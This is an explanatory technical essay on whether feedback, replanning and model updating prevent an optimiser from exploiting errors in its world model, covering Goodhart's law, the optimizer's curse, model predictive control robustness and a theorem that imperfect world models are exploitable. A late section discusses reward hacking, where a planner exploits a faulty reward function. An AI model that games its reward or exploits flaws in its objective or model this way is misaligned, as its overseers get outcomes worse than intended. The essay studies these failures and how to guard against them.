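# Whether replanning and continual model updating stop an optimiser from exploiting its model's errors

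## What is the fixed-model Goodhart problem, and what is meant to remove it?

The fixed-model Goodhart problem is that an optimiser planning with an unchanging model of the world tends to choose plans whose predicted value comes from the model's mistakes. In outline, an oil refinery's controller and a robot with a learned simulator both use a model to predict the results of the available actions, then take the action whose predicted result scores best. No such model is exactly right. The planner passes over good plans whose value the model underestimates, and because it searches for the highest score, it tends to choose plans whose value the model overestimates.

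The usual remedy is feedback. After each action, the controller observes the result, plans again, and sometimes revises the model too. Few engineers would carry out a whole plan without these checks. People disagree about whether feedback removes the problem or only postpones it.

### Goodhart's law

The name comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began targeting the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, which the oil shock and a property boom and bust could partly explain. But the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) being struck that the breakdown looked most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that an observed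 regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited empirical observation. Marilyn Strathern wrote the better-known version in 1997, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure".

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, distinguishes the law from the ordinary warning against spurious correlations, with which it is easily confused. The regularities that Goodhart had in mind are genuine, but they depend heavily on the institutions in force while the data accumulated. A planner's model can likewise fit every observation so far and still predict wrongly once the planner's actions change the conditions that produced those observations.

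Later writers extended the law to almost any case in which optimising a proxy for a goal goes wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these cases into four types. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the world into a region where the relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the intervention itself breaks the link between them, as when someone relies on a wind-speed model to build so many windmills that they slow the wind. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals breaks the link.

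Extremal Goodhart is a clear case of a wrong world model, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of it. In model insufficiency, the model is too simple. For example, a low-degree polynomial fits the observed range because the higher-order terms are small there, but optimisation then moves to where they are large. In a change of regime, the model has the right relation for the observed range, but a different relation holds outside it. Regressional Goodhart also affects any model fitted to finite data, because its predictions contain noise. Causal Goodhart is harder to classify, because Manheim and Garrabrant say that it requires no mistaken understanding but also list mistaken understanding among its causes. It does involve a wrong model when a planner's model leaves out the effects of the planner's own actions. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party, who may use any of the other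 mechanisms.

### Why selection favours errors

The regressional case has an exact mathematical treatment in decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate.

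The proof takes two lines, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets it out. Write *v* for an option's true value and *e* for its estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate the pick, and the option with the highest true value the best. Then

*e*(pick) − *v*(pick) ≥ *e*(pick) − *v*(best) ≥ *e*(best) − *v*(best).

The first inequality holds because the pick can't truly be worth more than the best option, and the second holds because the pick has the highest estimate. The last expression averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the first expression, which is the disappointment, averages at least zero. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the noise.

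The size of the effect depends on how many options compete and how much their true values differ. If three options are all truly worth 0 and their estimates scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. With ten such options it is 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced the figures for three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ. At Δ = 2, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21, where the original table had 0.05.

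Now suppose the true values also vary, following a standard normal distribution, and each estimate adds independent standard normal noise. The estimates then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, and the largest of a hundred averages about 2.51 by the approximation in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Multiplying these by 1.41 gives the average estimate for the best-looking option, which is about 2.2 with ten options and 3.5 with a hundred. Because value and noise have equal variance, an option's true value is on average half its estimate. The best-looking option is therefore worth about 1.1 on average with ten options and 1.8 with a hundred.

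Disappointment, the gap between what the model predicted and what happened, therefore grew from 1.1 to 1.8 as the search widened, but the true value of the choice also rose. Both are higher still with ten billion options, where the estimate is about 9.1 and the true value about 4.6. Andrew Gelman makes the general point in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that a naive estimate of the outcome comes out too high, but the optimiser isn't necessarily deciding badly. Any test of whether feedback protects a planner has to distinguish disappointment from harm, which is a real outcome worse than the one the planner could have had by searching less or staying put.

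However, a wider search can easily do harm if the agent has one option that it knows is worth exactly 1, and all the rivals are truly worth 0 but have the same unit noise in their estimates. Unlike in the earlier example, only the bad options are noisy. With one rival, the agent chooses wrongly 16% of the time, because that is how often the rival's estimate comes out above 1. With ten rivals it chooses wrongly 82% of the time, and with a hundred practically always, so the average real outcome falls from 0.84 to 0.18 to nearly 0. Control engineers and AI researchers worry about this pattern in particular, because a model tends to be most reliable about familiar behaviour and least reliable about the unfamiliar plans that a wide search turns up. Model exploitation occurs when the model ranks one policy above another, the true ranking is the reverse, and the optimiser follows the model.

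An error common to all plans does not do this damage, because overstating every plan by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share components, such as the amount of oil under a field that several drilling plans would exploit, and that this positive correlation reduces the disappointment.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with a prior expectation and gives noisier estimates less weight. In the example with a hundred normal options, this means halving every estimate, which removes the disappointment but doesn't change the choice. In the example with the known option, it does change the choice, because an agent that knew how the alternatives usually turn out would discount their estimates and keep the known option. Ben-Haim objects by asking where the probability distributions come from. For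 a planner with a world model, the question is how it could know in advance where that model is wrong and by how much. Feedback is attractive partly because it does not seem to require this knowledge.

### Plant, model and three kinds of correction

Control engineers call the real system the plant. If the plant is in state *x* and the planner takes action *u*, the next state is *f*(*x*, *u*). The model is the planner's approximation of *f*, written *g*(*x*, *u*; θ), where θ is the model's adjustable parameters. The objective is the function that scores predicted outcomes, and it can be wrong even when the predictions are right.

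Model predictive control (MPC) is the standard way to plan with feedback, and chemical plants and refineries have used it since the 1980s. At each step the controller

1. measures the current state of the plant;
2. uses the model to find the sequence of actions with the best predicted score over a fixed number of steps, the horizon;
3. carries out only the first action of that sequence;
4. goes back to the measurement and starts again.

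In its basic form, MPC plans as if the current best estimate of the model were exactly true, an assumption called certainty equivalence. When an agent learns a model, computes the best policy for it and deploys that policy, this assumption can lead to what Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) call planner overfitting in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its training data.

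They also prove a bound on how much value a planner loses, compared with the best possible policy, when it chooses from a given set of policies. The loss is at most the shortfall of the best policy in the set plus twice the largest gap, over all policies in the set, between a policy's value in the model and its value in reality. Enlarging the set cannot raise the first term or lower the second. In randomly generated problems with ten states, Arumugam and colleagues found that planning over deliberately noisy policies, which cannot fit the model as closely, worked better than unrestricted planning. The best amount of noise fell as the model received more data.

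Model errors can be parametric or structural. A parametric error can be removed by changing the model's parameters, θ. For example, if a model of a heated room assumes that each kilowatt-hour warms the room by 2 degrees, but the true figure is 1.5, setting θ to 1.5 removes the error. A structural error remains at every setting of the parameters. If someone opens and closes a window, the same kilowatt-hour might warm the room by 1.5 degrees at one time and 0.5 at another, and if the model has no variable for the window, no single value of θ is right for both.

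"Feedback" can mean three repairs here. The mildest is to observe the state and replan. The room is at 16 degrees and the target is 20. The model predicts that 2 kilowatt-hours will be enough, but the room reaches only 19. The controller reads the thermometer and adds another half kilowatt-hour, which brings the room to 19.75, and one more round brings it within a tenth of a degree of the target. The model's figure for the heater is still wrong, because replanning changes only the starting point of each prediction.

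A controller that refits parameters would compare the 3 degrees it got with the 4 it expected, set θ to 1.5, and reach 20 in the second round. When the window also affects the temperature, refitting keeps adjusting θ to fit the window's latest effect. The model then needs a structural change, such as a new variable for the window. A person may have to add it, or the learning method has to be flexible enough to find it. Model updating covers both refitting and restructuring, neither of which is part of replanning alone.

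### A door four steps away

The heated-room example makes replanning look more effective than it is, because an action based on the wrong model still moves the temperature in the right direction. Suppose instead that an agent earns 1 for every step it stays at its starting position. A door is four steps away, and the model wrongly predicts a single reward of 100 for going through it. The agent uses MPC with a horizon of ten steps. The model predicts a score of 10 for staying put and 100 for going through the door, so the agent sets off. It replans after every step, finds itself exactly where the model predicted, and continues towards the door.

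Suppose the door is really a wall with a door painted on it. On the fifth step the agent pushes and does not move. If it replans without updating its model, it correctly observes that it is still in front of the painted door, but the model still predicts 100 for a push, against 6 for walking four steps back and earning 1 on each of the remaining six. The agent pushes again, gets the same observation and makes the same plan, so it keeps pushing at the wall forever, giving up 1 per step. Planning more often would not help, because the agent already measures its state correctly and the error is in the model's prediction.

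An agent that also updates its model strikes out the door after the first failed push. It walks back and starts earning again on the tenth step. The error has cost it nine steps' reward, four on the way out, one at the wall and four on the way home. (If real doors sometimes stuck, one failure would not settle the matter, and every further push would cost another 1.)

This repair works because the model can be revised about whether the door opens. Suppose instead that the model treated every door as passable and could adjust only the size of the prize. A refit could then account for the missing reward only by lowering its estimate of the prize. The agent would go home, which is the right decision, but its model would still be wrong about doors, so it would set off just as readily for the next painted one.

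Now suppose the door is real and opens onto a cliff. The first four steps go as the model predicts, so the agent gets no warning. On the fifth it falls, and it receives no reward from then on. Replanning and updating both learn from the consequences of an action, but here the first consequence that reveals the model's error is a fall the agent can't recover from. Replanning has no useful state left to plan from, and updating would correct the agent's belief about the door too late to help. Anything that could prevent the fall has to act before the fifth step.

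### The two views

On one view, the problem arises almost entirely because the model is fixed. To exploit an error in its model, an agent has to act, and the action produces an observation that contradicts the model. Optimisation then helps to find errors, because it leads the agent to the optimistic mistakes that affect its decisions and not to the ones that never would. The agent is set back by each mistake once, as with the nine steps at the wall, and benefits from the corrected model for as long as it runs. Since MPC commits the agent to only one action at a time, most errors have little time to do damage.

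This view has some theoretical support. Arumugam and colleagues cite work going back to 1998 that guarantees near-optimal behaviour for agents that keep updating their model and deliberately explore promising, unfamiliar parts of the environment. Their paper also gives a bound on how far a model's estimates of the value of policies can be from the true values. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies considered, and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. An optimiser that squares the number of policies it can consider therefore needs at most twice the data to keep the same guarantee. By this measure, collecting more data should fairly easily make up for a wider search.

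The opposing view is that an optimiser can keep exploiting its model's errors after each correction. The planner searches the corrected model for the plan with the highest predicted score, and that plan is again likely to be one whose value the model overstates. When there are enormously many possible plans, these errors may not run out in any period that matters, and a more capable search finds more of them. The guarantee about data also assumes a given number of samples of every action in every state. Collecting these is only tedious in a maze, but where some actions are catastrophic, it means taking those actions.

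Not every error produces the observation that would expose it. A plan built on a false belief may keep the agent away from evidence against that belief. Refitting the model does not remove a structural error, which turns up somewhere else. Correction also takes time, since the observation, the model revision and the new plan must all come before the next harmful action. An optimiser that can find an error and complete a damaging plan before the correction is finished will already have done the harm.

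## Which model errors does feedback with replanning correct?

A plant with one state variable shows what replanning can do while the model stays fixed. Let *x* be the distance from a target at zero. In the model, an action *u* adds its full amount to the state, *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*), so the best plan from any position is *u* = −*x*, which should reach the target in one step. In the plant, the action has *b* times the predicted effect, so *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *b*·*u*(*t*).

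Suppose *b* is 0.5 and the state starts at 10. The planner chooses −10, but the plant moves only to 5. A controller that carries out its plan without measuring the state again does nothing more, because its model predicts that the plant has reached the target, so the error of 5 is permanent. A controller that replans measures 5, chooses −5, reaches 2.5, and continues to halve the error with each step.

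Putting *u* = −*x* into the plant's equation gives *x*(*t*+1) = (1 − *b*)·*x*(*t*). Each round multiplies *x* by 1 − *b*, so the distance shrinks whenever *b* lies between 0 and 2.

| Strength of the action, *b* | State after each round |
|--|--|
| −0.5 | 10, 15, 22.5, 33.75 |
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 |
| 1 (the model is right) | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 |
| 2 | 10, −10, 10, −10 |
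| 2.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 |

Replanning therefore still brings the plant to the target if the model overstates the strength of the actions by any factor, or understates it by a factor of less than two. It fails if the model has the sign wrong, because every correction then pushes the plant further away. The prediction is off by (*b* − 1)·*u*, and *u* shrinks as the state approaches the target, so the same percentage error in the model causes smaller and smaller prediction errors.

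Timing errors are harder to correct. If each action takes effect one step later than the model predicts, the controller measures no change after its first action and applies the same correction again. The loop is then stable only for *b* between 0 and 1, half the earlier range. At *b* = 1, where the model has the strength of the action exactly right, the state cycles endlessly through 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0.

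Replanning more often makes this worse if the delay is a fixed length of time. Halving the interval between plans then turns one step of delay into two, which narrows the stable range to *b* between 0 and about 0.62. The planner now orders three full corrections before the effect of the first appears in its measurements.

A planner that penalises large actions can tolerate more error. In *Beyond inherent robustness*, Kuntz and Rawlings (2024) give an example with the same model, equal penalties on the squared deviation and the squared action, a horizon of two steps, and actions limited to between −1 and 1. The best first action is −0.6*x*, up to that limit. The state converges for any *b* between 0 and 10/3. Above 10/3 it never settles, but the limit on actions keeps it bounded.

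Without the action limit, the same factor of 0.6 keeps the loop stable under a one-step delay for *b* up to about 1.67. But the controller is slower. With a perfect model, it leaves 40% of the distance after each step, while the full-step controller leaves none. Heath and Wills prove a more general result for linear MPC in *The inherent robustness of constrained linear model predictive control*. If the plant is stable on its own and doing nothing is always an allowed plan, a large enough penalty on actions makes the loop robustly stable for any horizon.

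### Guarantees for small errors

Control theorists call the protection that ordinary MPC gets from feedback alone its inherent robustness. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, add a disturbance to the plant at every step and an error to every measurement. They prove that if these stay below some bound δ, the distance from the target after *k* steps obeys

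|*x*(*k*)| ≤ β(|*x*(0)|, *k*) + γ(*w*),

where *w* is the size of the largest disturbance. The first term fades to zero with time, so the starting position stops mattering. The second term depends only on the disturbances and is small when they are small. The plant therefore ends up near the target, though not necessarily at it. A model error counts as a disturbance equal to the gap between the predicted next state and the real one.

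The theorem requires a continuous model and continuous costs, a bounded range of actions, and a cost that rises with distance from the target. The plan must also end inside a region around the target where a known backup controller would keep the predicted cost falling. The planner can use any allowed plan that is no worse than a starting guess carried over from the previous step, which is useful because nonlinear planning problems are often too hard to solve exactly in the time available. However, Allan and colleagues prove only that some positive δ exists, and it may be tiny for a given plant.

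Under stronger assumptions, Kuntz and Rawlings show that the state converges to the target itself, not just near it. The cost must be quadratic, the plant's equations must have continuous derivatives, and the target must remain a resting point of the plant despite the error. Convergence is then exponential for every sufficiently small parametric error. The scalar plant meets the resting-point condition because it stays at *x* = 0 when *u* = 0, whatever the value of *b*.

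A counterexample shows why smoothness matters. The next state is the square root of |*x* + *b*·*u*|, with the same sign as *x* + *b*·*u*. Close to the target at zero, the planner again chooses *u* = −*x*, and the square root magnifies any small remainder in *x* + *b*·*u*. If the action is 25% stronger than the model predicts, the plant moves away from the target whenever it is closer than 0.25, and it ends up alternating between 0.25 and −0.25.

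Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, also require the model to be exact at the target, and elsewhere let its error grow in proportion to the size of the state and action. They test their bounds on an inverted pendulum, using a numerical approximation of its motion as the model, with a proportional error of about 1.5 parts in a million. Their theorem guarantees stability for every horizon of 45 steps or more, while an earlier theorem covers only a small range of horizons. They add that their bounds may be fairly conservative, so a real plant could tolerate much more error than the proofs allow. McAllister and Rawlings (2021) report that in industry, feedback alone often provides enough robustness.

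None of these theorems applies to the agent in front of the painted door. Its target is behind a wall, so the plant has no resting point there, and the difference between a door and a wall is too large for any small δ to bound.

### Errors that leave a standing offset

Suppose the scalar plant also drifts by a constant *d* = 2 per step, which the model leaves out. With *b* = 1, the planner chooses −*x* at each step and the drift adds 2, so the state settles 2 away from the target. With *b* = 0.5, it settles 4 away. Replanning never removes this offset, because every new plan ignores the drift.

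Offset-free MPC removes the offset by adding an estimated disturbance to the model. After each step, the controller takes the difference between the observed and predicted states, assumes it will recur, and allows for it in the next action. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the controller infers the disturbance from measurements as it would another state variable, so the method is closer to replanning than to model updating.

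In the example, the action becomes −*x* minus the estimated drift. Starting at the target with *b* = 1, the state drifts to 2, returns to 0 and stays there. With *b* = 0.5, it goes 0, 2, 2, 1, 0, −0.5, −0.5, −0.25 and converges to 0. The controller then holds the state at the target even though its model is still wrong: the estimated drift settles at 4, while the real drift is 2, because the estimate also includes the effect of the actions being weaker than the model assumes.

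The tradeoff is that the stable range of *b* narrows from between 0 and 2 to between 0 and 4/3, because the controller now responds to each surprise twice, once to remove the deviation and once to prevent the next one.

The general rule behind this method is the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham established for linear systems in the 1970s. To cancel a persistent disturbance completely, a controller must contain a model of how that disturbance evolves. An estimation method designed for a constant drift can cancel one. If the drift grows by 1 every step, the estimate is always one step out of date, and with *b* = 1 the state stays 1 away from the target.

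For more than twenty years, research on offset-free MPC assumed that the loop was stable and proved that the offset would then vanish. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Offset-free model predictive control*, gave the first general proof of stability for nonlinear plants. In their work on mismatch, they explain that the state converges fully only if the plant's steady state varies continuously with its parameters, the parameters settle, and the estimation errors die out. The stability proof in *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) is similarly restricted, since it assumes that the mismatch is mild enough to keep the disturbance estimates within fixed bounds.

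### What a small parametric error costs

A stable loop can still perform poorly. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) bound the performance lost by a certainty-equivalent controller on a noisy linear plant with a quadratic cost. If the estimated parameters are within ε of the true ones, the controller's long-run average cost exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times ε².

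The scalar plant shows the same pattern. Suppose random noise with a variance of 1 is added at each step, and the loss is the squared deviation alone. The average loss is 1/(1 − (1 − *b*)²), against 1 for a controller that knows *b*. The excess is 1% if *b* is 0.9 and 4% if it is 0.8, so doubling the error quadruples the excess. At 0.5 the excess is 33%, and at 0.1 it is 426%, far more than the square of the error would suggest. Small errors add little because the loss varies smoothly with the controller's setting and is at its minimum at the best setting, so a slight change there barely affects it.

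Planning with a linear model works much better than the optimizer's curse might suggest. The model has few parameters, and an error in one of them shifts the predictions for similar plans together, so a wider search won't find isolated plans that the model badly overvalues.

The result holds only if the error ε is small enough to begin with and the cost penalises every kind of deviation and every kind of action. The version with an explicit constant also requires that the actions can steer the plant from any state to any other. The constant becomes very large when even the best controller barely stabilises the plant. The real plant must also be linear, so the theorem covers parametric error but not structural error.

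### Designs that a tiny error can destabilise

How small a model error must be for feedback to correct it depends heavily on the controller's design. Moldenhauer and colleagues credit Rudolf Kalman with showing in 1964 that a linear-quadratic controller that measures the whole state has guaranteed margins. This means the loop stays stable even if the controller's actions are stronger, weaker or later than the model predicts, within fixed limits. These margins apply only to errors with a particular structure.

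In 1978 John Doyle showed that no such guarantee exists when the controller measures only part of the state and must estimate the rest. His example has two state variables that both grow on their own. The sensor measures the first, and the action drives the second. The designer chooses a penalty *q* on deviations and a value σ for how strongly noise disturbs the system. The optimal gain, or strength of response, is 2 + √(4 + *q*) for the controller and 2 + √(4 + σ) for the estimator.

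If the real actions are *m* times as strong as the model predicts, the loop is stable only if *m* is less than 1 + 1/(product of the two gains). At *q* = σ = 60, both gains are 10, so actions just over 1% too strong make the loop unstable. Larger values of *q* and σ make the margin arbitrarily small, so in this example asking for a tighter optimum makes the controller more fragile.

Kuntz and Rawlings point out that every linear-quadratic loop has some margin, but no minimum margin holds for all of them. Doyle's example is therefore consistent with the result of Mania and colleagues, which also covers partly measured plants. Their guarantee holds only when the model error is below a threshold that depends on the plant and can be extremely low.

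Nonlinear MPC can have no margin for model error. Allan and colleagues cite 2004 work by Grimm and others, who found controllers that are stable with an exact model but unstable under arbitrarily small perturbations. A plant with two coordinates shows how this can happen. An action *u* between 0 and 1 multiplies the first coordinate by 1 − *u* and sets the second to *u* times the plant's current distance from the origin. The planner looks two steps ahead, and its plan must end exactly at the origin. When the first coordinate is not zero, the only plan that works is *u* = 1 followed by *u* = 0. When it is zero, *u* = 0 reaches the origin in one step.

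From (1, 0), the plant should go to (0, 1) and then to (0, 0). If a disturbance adds 0.001 to the first coordinate at every step, the plant is at (0.001, 1) after the first action. Its first coordinate is not zero, so the planner starts the two-step plan again, chooses *u* = 1, and the plant ends up almost where it was. This repeats forever, however small the disturbance. Every plan would bring the plant close to the target in two steps, but the controller only carries out the first step of each. A controller that carried out both steps without replanning would finish within 0.002 of the target.

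Here replanning causes the failure. Allan and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the plan to end in a region of some size around the target rather than at a single point. Grimm and others also found that linear-quadratic MPC does not have the problem, even with the usual linear limits on states and actions.

### When error grows faster than feedback can reduce it

Better design can repair these controllers, but one limit applies to every controller. Suppose a plant's deviation grows by a factor *a* at each step, and the controller's information places the state only within an interval of width 1. One step later, the interval is *a* wide. An action shifts the interval but cannot narrow it. Only a new observation can narrow it, and one that identifies which of *M* equal parts contains the state reduces the width to *a*/*M*. If *M* is smaller than *a*, the interval widens every round,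 and eventually the controller cannot keep the plant near the target.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, prove that stabilising a plant with growth factor *a* takes at least the whole-number part of *a*, plus 1, distinct messages per step, and that this many is enough. A plant with a growth factor of 3 needs four messages, which is two bits. One bit per step is enough for any growth factor below 2, a range that Kostina and colleagues say includes many realistic systems. The controller can therefore keep such a plant stable while learning very little about its state at each step.

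When several components of the state grow, their requirements add up. The number of bits per step, *R*, must satisfy

*R* > Σ log₂|λ*ᵢ*|,

where the sum runs over the growth factors λ*ᵢ* that are larger than 1 in size. Growth factors of 4, 2 and 0.5 call for more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits, and the shrinking component adds nothing. This is the data-rate theorem. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits versions of it to several groups, including Nair and Evans, and Sahai and Mitter, for plants with noise.

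The theorem covers only stability. According to *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015), the minimum rate for stability does not depend on the noise, but the rate needed for a given level of performance does.

It also assumes that the controller knows how fast the deviation grows. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (Okano and Ishii, 2014) drops this assumption and allows the growth factor to be anything within ±ε of its estimate. Even a perfect measurement of *x* then leaves the next state uncertain by ε·|*x*| in either direction. If ε is 1 or more, a controller that keeps the same model may never get the deviation to shrink, however good its sensors are.

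Below that ceiling, a worse model needs better observations. By Okano and Ishii's formula, a plant whose growth factor is known to be 3 needs more than 1.58 bits per step. If the factor is known only to be between 2.5 and 3.5, the threshold rises to 2.04 bits. It would be 1.81 bits if the factor were known to be 3.5, so the uncertainty itself raises the threshold. These figures are exact for plants with one variable and for controllers that never narrow their range for the growth factor.

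The data-rate theorem gives a precise condition under which feedback cannot keep up with error. If uncertainty about the plant's state grows between observations by a larger factor than each observation can reduce it, a better planner cannot help. The theorem does not describe an optimiser that selects overvalued plans, and it applies equally to controllers that do no optimising. It also does not carry over directly to nonlinear plants. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) cautions that the analogous growth rate is not automatically the threshold for a nonlinear loop, and that a plant can remain predictable while following the wrong path after a fault.

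Limits on the actions create another point of no return. If a deviation doubles at each step and an action can then reduce it by at most 1, the controller cannot correct a deviation above 1, even if it measures the state perfectly and replans at every step. With the best available actions, a deviation of 1.1 grows to 1.2 and then to 1.4. The agent that has stepped off the cliff is an extreme case.

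### Planning for the worst error

Engineers respond to these limits by allowing for model error before they act. In robust MPC, every plan must satisfy the constraints for every disturbance in a set that the designer fixes in advance. One version, min-max MPC, picks the plan whose worst-case outcome is best. Tube MPC usually takes less computation. It uses the model to plan a central path and adds a simple feedback rule that keeps the real plant within a known distance of that path. The planner keeps the whole region within that distance, called the tube, inside the constraints.

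Suppose the scalar plant should run as high as possible without ever exceeding 20, and the engineers know that the model's prediction is off by at most 3 per step. A feedback rule that cancels each error one step later keeps the plant within 3 of the central path, so that path can be no higher than 17. If the actual errors never exceed 0.5, a path at 19.5 would have been safe, so the plant runs 2.5 units lower than necessary. If the state must also stay above 10, no path can satisfy both limits with an error bound above 5.

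The method therefore depends on the bound. Allan and colleagues note that designers often choose a conservative bound because the guarantees usually hold only within it, and they cite a finding that min-max MPC takes a lot of computation and often performs poorly. McAllister and Rawlings add that the set of possible disturbances is hard to characterise. Neural network models present the same difficulty. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) describes a robust controller for such models and finds that whether it has any workable plan depends mainly on how conservative the bound on the mismatch is.

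For linear-quadratic control, Mania and colleagues compare certainty equivalence, which treats the estimated model as exact, with a robust controller that Dean and others designed. The robust controller has a stability guarantee at much larger model errors, so it is the safer choice when the model is moderately wrong. However, the bound on its excess cost is proportional to the model error ε, whereas the bound for certainty equivalence is proportional to ε², so certainty equivalence works better when the model is very accurate.

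Unlike replanning, a robust plan can prevent the fall from the cliff. If the model errors the plan allows for include a door that opens onto a drop, the agent stays at home. But someone has to include that possibility, and an error bound estimated from ordinary doors would leave it out. Ben-Haim's question about where the probabilities come from also applies to error bounds.

### Holding a target and finding one

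Most of these results concern bringing a plant to a known state and keeping it there. Feedback works best on this task because the controller can measure the plant's distance from that state directly, so a model error that keeps the plant off target shows up in the measurements. Feedback helps less with choosing the best state to aim for, because the planner has to predict how well the plant would perform in states other than its current one.

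*Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues, 2021) surveys controllers that use feedback to look for an optimum. The simplest measures the plant's output and repeatedly adjusts the action in the direction that should improve the objective. It does not need a full model, but it does need the plant's sensitivities, meaning how much the settled output changes when the action changes. It rejects an unknown constant disturbance without estimating it.

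In one example, a plant's output settles at *b* times the action. The true value of *b* is 0.5, but the controller's model uses *b* = 1. If the target output is 10, the controller still reaches it by raising the action until the measured output is 10. The final action is 20, whereas 10 would have been enough according to the model.

Now suppose the task also penalises large actions, so the controller must minimise the sum of half the squared distance of the output from 10 and half the square of the action. The controller stops when it calculates from its sensitivity figure that a small change in the action would no longer lower this sum. Although it measures the output perfectly throughout, it stops at an action of 6.67 and an output of 3.33, where the sum is 44.4. The true minimum is 40, at an action of 4 and an output of 2.

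The result also depends on how fast the controller adjusts. Hauswirth and colleagues give an example with two equally good optima and a plant that takes time to respond to each action. From the same starting point, the loop can reach either optimum or diverge, depending on how strongly the controller reacts. If one optimum were worse than the other, the loop could settle there, and the measurements would not show that a better one existed.

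Large plants often combine the two tasks. An optimiser uses a model to choose a target, such as the most profitable temperature for a reactor, and a feedback controller holds the reactor at that temperature. Zero tracking error means that the reactor is at the chosen temperature, but it isn't evidence that this temperature is the most profitable. Testing that requires measuring the profit at other temperatures, and a reactor held at its target produces no such data.

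## How far ahead can a planner safely optimise an imperfect model?

An optimiser choosing between untried reactor temperatures needs a model that ranks them correctly by profit, even if the predicted profits are wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses correct ranking as its test of a safe model and examines when a model can pass it.

The setting is a Markov decision process, an environment with finitely many states and actions in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the average total reward it earns, with a reward *t* steps away multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The weights γ*ᵗ* add up to 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

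### Reversed rankings

Write *J*(π) for the value of a policy π in the real world and *Ĵ*(π) for its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

*J*(π) > *J*(π′) and *Ĵ*(π′) > *Ĵ*(π).

Such a pair can exist without any optimiser acting on it.

The main theorem excludes trivial models, which give every policy the same value, and models equivalent to the real world, which rank all policies in the same order as the real world does. Every other model is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy that takes every action with positive probability, together with all policies close enough to it. Each of these models therefore ranks some pair of policies backwards, rather than merely treating some unequal policies as equal.

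The theorem holds even for the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best one, however small the margin. Reversals are therefore not confined to terrible policies, where they would hardly matter because no planner would choose those policies. The theorem also holds for the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in each state, but it does not cover the set of fully deterministic policies, because that set is finite.

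The proof compares gradients, the directions in which a small change to the policy raises its value fastest. Suppose a policy has two settings, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. The model predicts a value of *x* + 0.1*y*, but the real value is *x* − 0.1*y*. The two gradients point in nearly the same direction, but raising *y* by 0.1 raises the predicted value by 0.01 and lowers the real value by 0.01. Whenever the gradients differ in direction, some small step has this effect. It is ruled out only if the gradients point in the same direction everywhere, in which case the predicted and real values rank all policies in the same order. The harder part of the proof shows that a model that correctly ranks the policies in one small neighbourhood must correctly rank all policies.

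### Small sets of policies

In 2022 Joar Skalse and others proved a similar theorem about reward hacking, where the planner predicts outcomes correctly but scores them with a faulty reward function. Their theorem also applies to any set of policies that contains an open set. They showed that for finite sets, there is always a non-trivial faulty reward function that ranks the policies differently from the true one but never reverses a pair. Gradually changing the true reward function until two policies tie, and stopping before they swap places, produces such a function. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from this result to exclude some degenerate sets of policies.

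The method does not carry over to world models. Rewards can take any values, but probabilities cannot be negative and must add up to 1, and a policy's value is not a linear function of them. In a counterexample with two states, each state has one rewarded action. One policy always takes the rewarded action, a second takes it in only one state, and a third never takes it. The policies rank in that order, from best to worst, whatever the transition probabilities are. Every model therefore gives the same ranking, so none can differ from the true ranking without reversing a pair.

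In the counterexample, no model can mislead the planner, although the paper presents the result as bad news. The counterexample shows only that some finite sets of policies have no safe but imperfect model. The conditions under which such a model exists remain an open question.

### Whether the planner follows the model's mistakes

In the example with two settings, a planner that trusts the model sets both *x* and *y* to 1. This gives a real value of 0.9, compared with 1 for the best choice and 0 for leaving both settings at zero, so the planner does well despite acting on a reversed ranking. If the model's value were *x* + 2*y* and the real value *x* − 2*y*, the same planner would get −1, which is worse than leaving both settings at zero. The theorem applies equally to both cases.

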